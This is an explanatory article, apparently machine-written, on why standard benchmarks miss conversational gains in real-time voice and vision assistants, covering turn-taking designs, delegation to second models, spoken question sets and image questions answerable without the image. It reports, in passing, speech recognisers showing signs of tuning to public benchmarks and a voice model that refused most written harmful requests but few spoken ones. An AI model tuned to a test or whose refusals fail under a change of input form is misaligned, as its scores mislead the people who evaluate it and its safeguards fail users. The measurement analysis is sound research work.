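# Why capability gains in real-time voice and vision assistants are hard to measure with standard benchmarks

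## How real-time voice and vision assistants work, and what a standard benchmark measures

A real-time assistant is an AI system that takes in live speech or video and replies by voice during the interaction. OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice and Google's Gemini Live are well-known examples. People use them to practise a language, get help while their hands are busy, or ask about something in front of a phone camera. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that count includes people who only dictate.

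Real-time voice and vision assistants have changed a great deal since 2024, and much of the change is in how they behave in conversation, such as how soon they answer, whether they wait through a pause, and what they do when someone talks over them. Researchers usually track progress in AI with fixed tests that have an answer key. These tests barely measure conversational behaviour, partly because of how the assistants work and partly because of how the tests work.

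### One question through three designs

Suppose someone cooking with the radio on asks a phone, "When's the last train to Leeds... on Sunday?" They pause for about a second before "on Sunday" while trying to remember which day the trip is. Trains run at different times on Sundays, so those two words change the answer.

The oldest design is the cascade, a voice system that chains speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis. Before the chain can start, the system has to determine that the user has finished speaking. Traditionally it uses a voice activity detector, which tracks the loudness of the incoming sound. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes older systems that ended the turn after about 300 milliseconds of quiet. If a user asks about trains to Leeds, pauses for a second and then adds "on Sunday", such a system ends the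 turn at "Leeds". The recogniser turns the sound so far into text, a language model (the sort of program behind written chatbots) composes an answer about tonight's trains, and a synthesiser reads it out, without taking "on Sunday" into account. Each stage waits for the one before it, which makes the reply slow. The text model also receives only the words, without the trailing tone from which a human listener would have known that more was coming.

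A turn-based voice model is a single model that takes in and produces speech but waits for the user's turn to end before replying. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode works this way. Because the model receives the audio directly, including hesitations, and responds in audio, the system loses less information and answers sooner. But a small separate detector still controls when the model may start. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the assistant cuts the user off if the detector ends the turn too early and feels sluggish if it ends the turn too late. The model may well be able to tell that "Leeds..." is unfinished, but the detector has already closed the turn. A silence-based detector can also mistake background noise, such as the radio, for the end of a turn.

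Full-duplex means able to listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in the newsletter The Batch, compares it to a telephone call and older designs to walkie-talkies. A full-duplex model receives sound continuously. Many times a second, without waiting for the user to hand over the turn, it selects an action: speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or use a tool such as web search. *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model that alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output. The pause in the kitchen lasts five of those rounds. In each round, the model can output silence or a backchannel, which is a short sign of attention such as "mhm" that does not claim the turn. Once the user says "on Sunday", the model can answer the whole question. If the user breaks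 in with "sorry, Saturday", the model takes that in while it is still talking.

Moshi, which the lab Kyutai released in 2024, runs in even finer steps. Every 80 milliseconds, it predicts the next bit of both its own audio and the user's, so its audio falls silent when the user starts to speak, without a speech detector.

The labels are used more loosely than this sequence suggests. A survey by Lu and colleagues counts more than a dozen recent systems that claim to be full-duplex, and they differ in where the decision to speak is made. Some add an outside controller to an ordinary chain of models. Google Duplex, a 2018 system that phoned restaurants to book tables, was a cascade with carefully tuned timing, and the survey still counts it as full-duplex. At the other end of the range, users could interrupt a 2024 model called Mini-Omni2 only by saying the set phrase "Stop Omni". The survey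 also reports a gap between what many designs could do in principle and what they do, which it attributes to the conversations used to train and test them. Knowing a system's architecture is therefore little help in predicting how it will treat the pause before "on Sunday", so someone has to test it.

ChatGPT's settings menu offers all three designs. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists them as Standard (a cascade), Advanced (turn-based) and Live (full-duplex). According to the same page, long pauses or background speech can make Live start talking even after the user has asked it to wait.

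### Delegation, and what the camera sends

A voice model that must produce sound several times a second has little time to reason, so it usually hands hard questions to another model and speaks the result. Uberti and Malkani describe how this works in GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex system. When a call begins, a server opens a session with a larger reasoning model and loads the opening context into it, so that the larger model is ready before it is needed. Once the user finishes a question, the voice model sends off a request and can say something like "let me look that up" while it continues listening. The larger model searches, reasons and returns an answer, which the voice model works into the conversation. Audio travels on a separate path, so a slow search delays the answer but doesn't freeze the call. The system from Thinking Machines works in much the same way, and passes along the full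 conversation where a simpler system might send only a query.

Any test score is harder to interpret when an assistant delegates questions to a second model. At its launch in July 2026, GPT-Live sent its hard questions to GPT-5.5. Since September, outside developers have been able to choose the second model, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and other companies' models as options. A test score for such an assistant measures both models together, so a developer can raise it by swapping in a stronger second model without changing the part that listens and speaks. Consistent with this, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that the biggest gains OpenAI published for GPT-Live came on the tasks it routes to GPT-5.5.

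Grading a conversation from its transcript poses a related problem, because the transcript leaves out much of the overlapping speech. A full-duplex conversation has no natural division into messages, but ChatGPT's display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety software require them. A server therefore reconstructs messages, using partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it was to speak. A quick "okay" from the assistant during the user's sentence may not become a message.

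Live video reached ChatGPT in December 2024, a day after Google launched similar features, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Some of these models receive video as a series of still images. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Send audio and video streams*, specifies one frame per second. Its sample code takes a picture, resizes it to 768 by 768 pixels, sends it and waits a second. The microphone delivers 16,000 audio samples per second.

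At one frame per second, an event that starts at a random moment and lasts $d$ seconds, with $d$ less than one, has a probability $d$ of appearing in any frame. A 0.3-second hand signal is therefore missed seven times out of ten. Steady repetition can be worse, because if someone does one knee bend per second, every frame may show the same posture. In *How does Gemini process videos?*, Anand quotes a warning from Google's documentation for uploaded video that one frame per second can lose the details of fast action. So a wrong answer about a quick movement may have nothing to do with how well the model understands pictures.

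In May 2026 Thinking Machines wrote that commercial live systems detect turns from sound alone, so a change in the camera image usually can't prompt a reply. The company was promoting a rival design, so it had a reason to emphasize this limitation. As of late October 2026, ChatGPT's newest voice design, Live, did not accept video or screen sharing, and users who wanted either had to switch back to Advanced.

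### The standard benchmark and its assumptions

A standard benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with reference answers, scored item by item and averaged into one number. Write $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its reference answer, $f(x_i)$ for what the system returns, and $s$ for a rule that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With $N$ items, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

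GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, works this way. The method is useful because anyone with the questions can rerun the test, every system answers the same questions, and the result is a single score.

The formula assumes that the input $x_i$ exists in full before the system starts to answer, that there is one correct answer $y_i$, that timing does not matter, and that $f$ is a property of the model, which a tester can examine apart from any network or microphone. These assumptions are reasonable for a written exam, but none of them holds for the conversation in the kitchen.

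Suppose a user asks about travelling to Leeds on Sunday but pauses after "Leeds". The assistant must either speak during the pause or wait, and its choice affects what the user says next. If it cuts in, the user will say "no, wait, Sunday", whereas a user who was allowed to finish might ask about the fare. Two assistants that start from the same question are soon in different conversations, and a fixed list of inputs can't fit both.

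More than one answer can be correct. During the pause, the assistant can stay silent or say a soft "mhm". Asking "Which day?" might be helpful or mildly irritating, depending on the person. Once the question is complete, the assistant can give the departure time, or say "let me check" as long as it follows up. A confident reply about tonight's last train is clearly a mistake, but if a tester fed in only the words up to "Leeds", that reply would match the answer key.

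Suppose the assistant finds the right Sunday train but takes six seconds to answer, and by then the user has given up waiting and is repeating the question. The answer still gets full marks under the formula, even though the assistant is now talking over the user. A test can also score timing. Thinking Machines built two small tests in which each item has an expected meaning and a time window, and a reply gets credit only if it conveys that meaning within that window.

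The remaining factors are the network and the microphone. In the kitchen, the assistant runs on a phone on a counter, with a radio nearby and Wi-Fi of uncertain quality. OpenAI lists overlapping speech, background noise, network conditions and microphone settings among the factors that affect what Live hears. The most concrete evidence comes from a silent test that Uberti and Malkani describe. Before releasing GPT-Live, OpenAI sent a small and growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both Advanced Voice Mode, which continued to serve users, and GPT-Live, whose output nobody heard. Under real traffic, a supporting component reached its limit earlier than load tests had predicted, causing delays. Distance between user and server added delay at several points. Long sessions strained memory, and ordinary disconnections exposed faults in the shutdown procedure. Short load tests had rarely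 revealed the session problems, which depended on elapsed time and accumulated state.

The engineers also found that dashboard totals hid problems on individual machines, and any single averaged score has the same weakness. This is a company's account of its own work, and it gives no figures for the delays. Still, engineers have little reason to invent faults in their own system, so it seems safe to conclude that the same voice model can respond with much longer delays for some users than for others.

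Psychologists who design tests use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. A score may miss part of that ability. For example, an exam on train times doesn't test whether an assistant waits for a speaker to add "on Sunday". A score may also reflect something extra, such as the strength of a second model behind the voice. Validity depends on the claim the score is used to support. A voice assistant's GPQA score is decent evidence that the whole system, including the second model, can answer hard science questions, but it is almost no evidence that the assistant has become better to talk to.

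### The launch of GPT-4o

The mismatch became obvious on May 13, 2024, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and sound together. Until then, ChatGPT's voice feature had been a cascade of separate models. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the cascade's average response latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply, was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the text model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320, which is about as fast as people answer each other and about 17 times faster than the GPT-4 cascade.

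According to the same announcement, GPT-4o matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on text, reasoning and coding. It set new highs on traditional multilingual, audio and vision benchmarks, but someone who read only the text scores would have concluded that hardly anything had changed. In *Hello GPT-4o*, published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) found no huge leap in "intelligence" but was extremely impressed by the audio demonstrations.

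The latency figures are OpenAI's own, and the company did not explain in the announcement how it measured them. The public could not try the new voice that day because OpenAI released text and image input first and held back the audio for more safety work. Average latency is also a limited measure of conversation. A turn detector that started a reply at every pause would improve the average but make the assistant worse.

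The demonstration also misled people, but in the opposite direction from the text scores. Viewers saw users interrupt GPT-4o mid-sentence and concluded that it could listen while it spoke. Lu and colleagues describe the race to copy GPT-4o and judge that the first imitators mostly handled one direction at a time. OpenAI now classifies Advanced Voice Mode, the product that grew out of the launch, as turn-based.

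Full-duplex products have since replaced that design. GPT-Live became the default in ChatGPT Voice in July 2026, replacing what *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026) describes as a GPT-4o-era model. This time OpenAI gave no latency figures at launch and relied on people's preferences after conversations of five to ten minutes. To judge whether such assistants are improving, researchers and companies now use question sets, timed tests, simulated callers, live video tests, ratings, user studies, service records and safety tests.

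## Question sets answered from recorded speech

The easiest way to test a voice assistant is to turn existing text questions into speech and play them to it. The tester rewrites anything hard to pronounce, such as symbols, then has a speech synthesiser read each question aloud or asks people to record it. A speech recogniser transcribes the assistant's spoken reply, and a program or a language model checks the transcript against a reference answer. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which introduces a speech model of the same name, uses this method. Whisper, a widely used recogniser, transcribed the spoken answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the transcripts.

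Most speech models also write out what they say, so many testers grade that text instead of transcribing the spoken answers. In the formula for a standard benchmark, only the input $x_i$ has changed, from text to sound. Each recording is still complete before the assistant starts to answer, and the grader still sees only text.

### VoiceBench

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) has become the usual test of this kind. It began with seven sets of questions and now has nine.

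| Subset | What the assistant hears | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | General requests in a synthetic voice | A model judge's rating from 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | Questions that people recorded on their own devices | A model judge's rating from 1 to 5 |
| WildVoice | Open-ended requests | A model judge's rating from 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | Factual questions in a range of accents | Agreement with a human-written answer |
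| MMSU | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | The right letter |
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | The right letter |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | The right answer |
| IFEval | Requests with a rule about format | Following the rule |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Refusing |

The overall score is an average over the nine question sets, with the 1-to-5 ratings converted to a 100-point scale. To make the questions suitable for speech, the researchers dropped mathematics and coding and capped each recording at 30 seconds. Some items are still unnatural to say to a phone. An MMSU item, for example, lasts 24 seconds on average and consists of a question, four options and an instruction to pick A, B, C or D. In separate experiments, the researchers varied the speaker's age and accent, added noise and echo, and inserted hesitations and grammatical slips. They graded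 only text, not the assistant's speech, because several of the systems they tested in 2024 could not speak and they wanted a fair comparison.

Top scores on VoiceBench leave little room for improvement. *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (Chen, Ku and colleagues, October 2026) lists a best score of 90.5, for a turn-based model called BR-Voice, and a score of 86.8 for the audio version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Anyone who relied on this table would conclude that two years of work on voice assistants had produced less than four points of progress.

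Full-duplex models rank low in the same table. Moshi scores 29.5, while Diffuplex, the full-duplex NVIDIA model that the paper introduces, scores 82.3. That is a large gain in what such a model knows, but readers can infer almost nothing from the score about how it converses. NVIDIA trained two versions of Diffuplex's turn-taking on top of the same frozen answer generator. In a synthetic test, the version whose training included a corpus of fast-paced conversation started talking in 68% of the pauses, compared with 38% for the version trained without that corpus. The two versions would behave very differently for someone who pauses mid-sentence to think, and no VoiceBench subset tests for that difference.

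### Natural speech with a fixed history

Real users ramble, correct themselves and refer back to things they said minutes ago. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tries to reproduce this behavior in a repeatable test. Researchers at the data company Scale AI used language models to search for ways to make voice models fail, then turned the successful tactics into short strategy notes. People improvised conversations with either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a clear mistake, with the notes as an optional guide. They then wrote yes-or-no criteria for a correct final reply. The test contains 452 conversations of three to eight turns, from 47 speakers, with 1,712 criteria.

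The conversations test four abilities, and the counts come from Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard:

- Inference memory (132 conversations) means using an earlier detail without a reminder, such as a nut allergy when the user later wants a dessert. In 42 of these the detail is only in the sound. Heavy rain in the background of the first turn, for example, should affect a later suggestion about what to wear.
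- Instruction retention (120) means keeping to rules that the user set earlier.
- Self-coherence (83) means not abandoning a correct statement just because the user questions it.
- Voice editing (117) means following spoken corrections, as when someone orders four plants and then changes the number to six in the same breath.

Every model under test receives the same history, with the user's turns as audio and the assistant's earlier turns as text, and produces only the last reply. A model judge, which agreed closely with human graders, checks the text of that reply, and the model passes only if it meets every criterion. Gosai and colleagues fixed the history because if a model answered the first turn in its own way, the user's recorded second turn might no longer make sense. But a fixed history also removes the consequences of the model's own earlier mistakes. And since each user turn arrives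 as a finished file, a person who orders four plants and then changes the number to six always gets to finish the correction, whereas a live assistant might have interrupted before hearing it.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answering in text, had the highest score when the benchmark came out, at 54.65%. Models that could answer in text or speech averaged 19.4% in text and 16.8% when they also had to speak. Voice editing was the hardest of the four abilities, with an average score of 18%. The contributors kept only conversations in which a model had already made a mistake, so a low score does not mean that assistants fail most ordinary conversations.

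Scores have since risen quickly. Among models that answer aloud, OpenAI's GPT Realtime, from August 2025, scored 20.35%, and its successor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, scored 34.73%. GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, scored 48.45%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. So a fixed question set can measure progress in following a spoken conversation, as long as its questions are hard enough and come from real speech.

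The choice of recordings affects the scores. Gosai and colleagues transcribed most of the human turns and had a synthesiser read them aloud. With the synthetic voice, GPT Realtime's score when answering in text rose from 24.2% to 29.4%, presumably because the voice was slower and tidier. The models that answered aloud did slightly worse with it, which the researchers could not explain.

### Timing, voice and tone

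Timing is the easiest omission to quantify. Developers can set how much GPT-Realtime-2 reasons before it answers. On Big Bench Audio, a set of written reasoning puzzles read aloud by a synthesiser, the model scored 71.8% at the minimal setting and 96.6% at the high one. The first sound of its reply came after 1.12 seconds at minimal and 2.33 seconds at high. The high setting thus adds about 25 points and about 1.2 seconds of silence, but the accuracy score reflects only the gain. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) cites the Big Bench Audio result at the high setting and the Audio MultiChallenge result at an even slower one, "xhigh", although the default setting is low.

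Gosai and colleagues found that models with longer answers tended to meet more criteria, with the number rising almost linearly with length. After reviewing the Gemini models' answers, they concluded that better understanding explained the high scores more than padding did. That is reassuring about the ranking, but the scores also leave out the time it takes to listen to a long answer, which a reader could skim in seconds.

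Grading only the text stream ignores how the assistant sounds, so a correct answer could get full marks even if the assistant mumbled it in a bored tone. Gosai and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their benchmark.

A system can do well on spoken questions by using only the words and ignoring tone and other sounds. Gosai and colleagues tested this by giving text models only Whisper's transcripts. On the tasks without sound cues or interruptions, GPT-5 passed 51.2% from the transcripts, while GPT Realtime passed 24.2% from the audio. On the 67 tasks that did involve sound cues or interruptions, GPT-5 still passed 35.8%, compared with GPT Realtime's 19.4%. The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models can guess some cues, especially emotional ones, from the surrounding words. A pass on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the model used the sound. The audio did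 help Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which passed 49.3% with it and 34.3% without it.

In *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, a simple cascade that passed text from OpenAI's transcriber to GPT-4o came sixth out of 17 systems. It did well partly because its recogniser handled noise better and partly because text captures most of what audio tasks require. It did badly on tasks with no speech to transcribe, such as identifying music. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares four speech models with five cascades on six tasks and finds that some speech model architectures resemble a cascade more closely than others. It also cites earlier work in which speech models relied on the transcript even to recognise emotion.

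*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether assistants use tone. Its authors work at Hume AI, a company that develops voice models. The Real World Voice EQ Bench, as it is called in full, has separate parts for speech synthesis, recognition, understanding and conversation. The conversation part covers 15 systems, some of them cascades, in 50 scenarios. The user may be hostile, in a hurry or on a bad phone line, or may say "yes" to something important while sounding frightened. Every system receives the same recordings of the user. Human listeners then rate the spoken replies instead of transcripts, without knowing which system produced each reply.

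For some of the scenarios, the researchers gave each system the same words once as audio and once as a transcript. A system that makes good use of tone should do better with the audio. On nine scenarios with natural speech, four systems did better with audio, one did the same and ten did worse. On ten scripted scenarios, ten did better and five did worse. Nine of the 15 systems changed direction between the two sets. GPT-Realtime-2 gained a steady 0.17 points from the audio, and the three Gemini systems hardly changed.

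With so few scenarios, the result for any one system is unreliable. Some of the losses might also come from misheard words, which are not a problem for a system that reads a transcript. Even so, if access to the sound reliably helped, most systems should have done better on the natural recordings, but most did worse. The finding that systems with access to audio don't necessarily use it therefore seems well supported, at least for emotional tone.

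The rankings also varied by ability. A cascade of Inworld's speech components and GPT-4o came first for responding to emotionally ambiguous speech, though its score of 3.36 was effectively tied with GPT-Realtime-2's 3.34. Another cascade, from Deepgram, had the most natural voice under difficult conditions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was best at recognising when a user's tone contradicted a spoken "yes" and at steering hostile callers back to their problem. Ayllon and colleagues report the abilities separately, and an average would hide most of what they found.

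### Which model earned the score

When an assistant delegates to a second model, even perfect grading wouldn't show which model was responsible for the score. GPT-Live's launch figures show how much this can matter. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1, at its high reasoning setting, answered 84.2% of GPQA's science questions correctly, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%. GPT-Live-1 could delegate to GPT-5.5 in both tests, while Advanced Voice Mode had no second model.

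A little algebra shows what such a score contains. Suppose the voice model hands over a share $d$ of the questions and the second model gets a share $b$ of those right. The voice model passes on a share $r$ of the right answers correctly, and it scores $v$ on the questions it keeps. Leaving aside lucky errors, the total is

$$S = d\,b\,r + (1-d)\,v.$$

OpenAI published $S$ but none of the four parts. With the invented values $d = 0.9$, $r = 0.95$ and $v = 0.45$, the assistant scores 64% if the second model gets 70% right, and 81% if the second model gets 90% right. The assistant's pauses, interruptions and tone of voice could be the same in both cases.

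Someone who asks a hard science question and now gets a correct answer still benefits. The voice model also accounts for some of the gain, because it has to recognise that a question is hard, pass on the right context and speak the result without garbling it.

In ChatGPT, the background model depends on the setting. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 uses GPT-5.5 Instant at its fastest setting and GPT-5.5 Thinking at the medium and high settings. Users on the free plan get a smaller voice model with GPT-5.5 Instant behind it, so the 84.2% doesn't apply to the assistant they use. OpenAI also said at launch that it would keep updating the background model, so the same setting may score differently a few months later.

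The scores that OpenAI published for developers in September 2026 come from several combinations of a voice model and a second model. GPT-Live-1, the voice model, was paired with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort for customer-service tasks, and with Terra at low effort for a test of using tools from hesitant speech. OpenAI names no second model beside its results for pauses, interruptions and speed of reply, which depend mainly on the voice model. A developer who picks one combination shouldn't expect to match all of these scores.

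When a voice model relies on a second language model, researchers can separate their contributions by measuring each step. *Context Spanning* (2026), on a full-duplex model that draws on an outside language model, reports how often the system received the correct reference text and, separately, how often it then answered correctly. If the first number is high and the second is low, the voice model is at fault. It also helps to name the second model, as Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) do in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, where they state that their system is competitive when it uses a large model, Qwen3-235B. The cleanest comparison would change one of the two models and keep the other fixed.

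In some designs the two models' contributions are harder to separate. In *KAME* (2025), the voice model starts to answer at once while a larger model reads the growing transcript and keeps sending it draft answers. These drafts can change what the voice model says next, so one spoken sentence may contain the work of both models.

### What question sets detect

These tests cost little to run. VoiceBench's original seven sets hold almost 5,800 recordings, and a developer can test a new model on all of them without recruiting anyone, whereas Hume AI needed 48,053 human ratings to compare 15 systems on 50 scenarios. Fixed recordings also make results repeatable. Chen, Yue and colleagues found that the ranking of assistants stayed much the same when they switched speech synthesisers.

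Public recordings are risky to test with because a model may have been trained on them. Ayllon and colleagues ran four checks for this on 11 speech recognisers. In one, they silenced names and numbers in recordings from a public test to see whether the recognisers wrote the missing words anyway. Most of the 11 showed signs of tuning to the benchmark in at least one check. Nobody has shown the same for VoiceBench, but its questions have been public since 2024, so a new model's high score deserves some caution.

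A spoken question set is most useful when the same model also answers the same questions in writing. The model's knowledge is the same in both tests, so any drop in the spoken score has to come from the switch to speech. The table gives overall VoiceBench scores for spoken and written questions.

| System | Questions as text | Questions as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o (cascade) | 89.5 | 87.2 |
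| Diffuplex, turn-taking off (nine subsets) | 90.1 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.6 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 74.3 | 37.5 |
| VITA | 75.4 | 34.7 |

VITA scored more than 40 points lower on spoken questions than on written ones, and on the spoken multiple-choice questions it did about as well as random guessing. LLaMA-Omni showed a loss even on written questions. It scored 74.3, while the Llama model it was built on scored 81.4 when run inside a cascade, so the speech training had apparently damaged the text model's abilities. Users might not notice either loss when chatting with an assistant that speaks fluently.

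Newer models lose less accuracy when questions are spoken, but a gap remains on harder questions. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reports a consistent drop on complex reasoning by voice, and customer-service tests with simulated callers also show a drop. The drop persisted when the models had more time to think, when the audio was very clear, and when a cascade kept the reasoning separate from the speech. Models that stream speech directly tended to give fluent wrong answers, which a pleasant voice makes harder to spot.

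Because the gap between spoken and written scores can be measured, developers can train models to narrow it. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that brought one small model, Phi-4-MM, to 79.8% on spoken reasoning questions. Before the training, the model had scored 78.4% on the written ones.

Comparing responses to text and speech can also reveal safety faults. LLaMA-Omni refused 98% of VoiceBench's harmful requests when they were written and 11% when they were spoken.

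## Image and video questions that can be answered without looking

Question sets are also used to test assistants with a camera, and each question comes with a picture or a recorded video clip. The systems tested are vision-language models, which combine a language model with a component that encodes images. Testers can measure how much the picture contributes by comparing scores with and without it. On many benchmarks, it contributes less than one would expect from a test of vision.

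A blind-solvable item is an image or video question that a model answers correctly without the image or video. If a benchmark has many of these items, a model can earn a high vision score mostly through language skills and general knowledge. Those abilities are little help when a user points a phone at a boiler and asks which warning light is on.

### Why some questions don't need the picture

Sometimes the wording of a question reveals the answer. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark for intuitive visual reasoning, asks what process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" leave few possibilities besides a flash flood or a debris flow. Without the picture, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was probably one of these, and cited uprooted trees as visible evidence.

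Some questions can also be answered from world knowledge. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026) gives an example from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The question is how many stages there are in a mosquito's development, and the answer is four regardless of the diagram. Another benchmark has a question about the colour of a toilet, for which "white" is probably correct.

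A model can also do well without looking at the images or videos by learning patterns in the answers, which are especially common where a program generated the questions from templates. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that the answer is "2" for more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test about videos of indoor spaces. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, while none of the 42 that offer a bookcase have it as the answer.

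### Image contribution

Image contribution is accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it:

$$C = A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{blind}}.$$

In an invented example, an assistant answers 60% of a picture test correctly with the pictures and 35% without them, so the pictures contribute 25 points. Its developer then swaps in a language model that knows more, and the scores rise to 70% and 45%. A leaderboard would show a ten-point gain in vision, but the pictures still contribute 25 points, so the scores are no evidence that the assistant has become better at recognising what is in front of the camera.

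The image's contribution to the score varies widely between skills. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, a paper from the data company DatologyAI, reports a contribution of 60.2 points for counting objects and 42.3 for locating them, but only 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. The company attributes the low figures to models guessing from the text. That is plausible for mathematics, where the question often contains most of the problem. But the contribution is also small when models do badly even with the image, and the models in this study were weak at spatial reasoning. The contribution also can't exceed 10 points for a model that scores 90% without the image, however well it handles images.

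Some researchers divide the blind score by the full score instead of subtracting, and the ratio is easy to misread because it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score $c$ that random guessing would earn:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{blind}} - c}{A_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

For one small model, the plain ratio was 0.83 on the BLINK benchmark and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of another benchmark, MathVerse, so the two looked equally flawed. The correction showed that they were quite different, with ratios of 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse. These figures imply that the model's blind score was only about 1.1 times the guessing rate on BLINK but about 1.5 times on MathVerse. Subtracting $c$ from both scores leaves $C$ unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer it.

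### How many items are blind-solvable

DatologyAI's researchers gave 27 small models (1 to 10 billion parameters) questions from 33 datasets without the images. They were building DatBench, a cleaned-up collection of such questions, and wanted to discard any that the models could answer this way. They discarded 72.07% of the items in the "general" category, which mixes everyday scenes with exam questions.

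That figure depends on how many models have to succeed before an item counts as solved. For open-ended questions, one of the 27 was enough. The researchers set a higher bar for multiple choice, because if 27 models picked at random among four options, the chance that at least one would be right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{27} \approx 0.9996.$$

The 72% is the share of items that at least one small model can answer correctly without looking, so any single model's blind score would usually be lower.

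*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured blind accuracy more directly. Five models from different companies answered each of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks eight times without the picture. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with figures. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so luck explains only part of these scores.

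Larger models show the same pattern. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, two of them made of video questions. Without any images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, though this figure is inflated because it doesn't correct for guessing. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading vision model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark's questions evidently contain patterns that predict the answers, which a model can learn from enough examples.

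If models do equally well on a question with and without its image, they can't necessarily answer it without looking, because they may be wrong both times. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, whose designers had tried to keep only questions that need the image. Three models did exactly as well without the image as with it on 303 of the 1,500 questions, or 20.2%, but randomly shuffling the blind results among the questions still gave 17.0%. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three answered correctly without the image on only 26. The designers' filtering seems to have worked fairly well, and quoting the 20.2% alone would give the opposite impression.

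### Training on the test set

A blind test shows what a model can already answer, but misses patterns it could learn from the benchmark. Brown and colleagues built a stress test to find them. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a different part held out each time, so that the model answers every question without having trained on it. They then compare the model's score with its score before training. For multiple choice, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option, and for numerical questions it reflects how close the answer comes.

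| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The researchers calculated the changes before rounding.) VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both use templates, have large learnable patterns. An ordinary blind test would have missed the patterns in VSI-Bench, because the untrained model did about as badly there as on MMStar. When the researchers kept all questions about the same room in the same part of the data, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0 points, so the model wasn't just learning the contents of particular rooms.

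MMMU has the opposite problem. The text-only model learned almost nothing from MMMU's questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from what it already knew. Brown and colleagues also compared three sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision on MMMU and found that using a larger language model raised the score more than providing the images did.

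Developers don't train deployed assistants on the answer key, but they do train them on questions that come from the same templates. When the researchers trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Only 1.6 points of the improvement depended on the video, which is very close to the invented example.

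### Do the repairs work?

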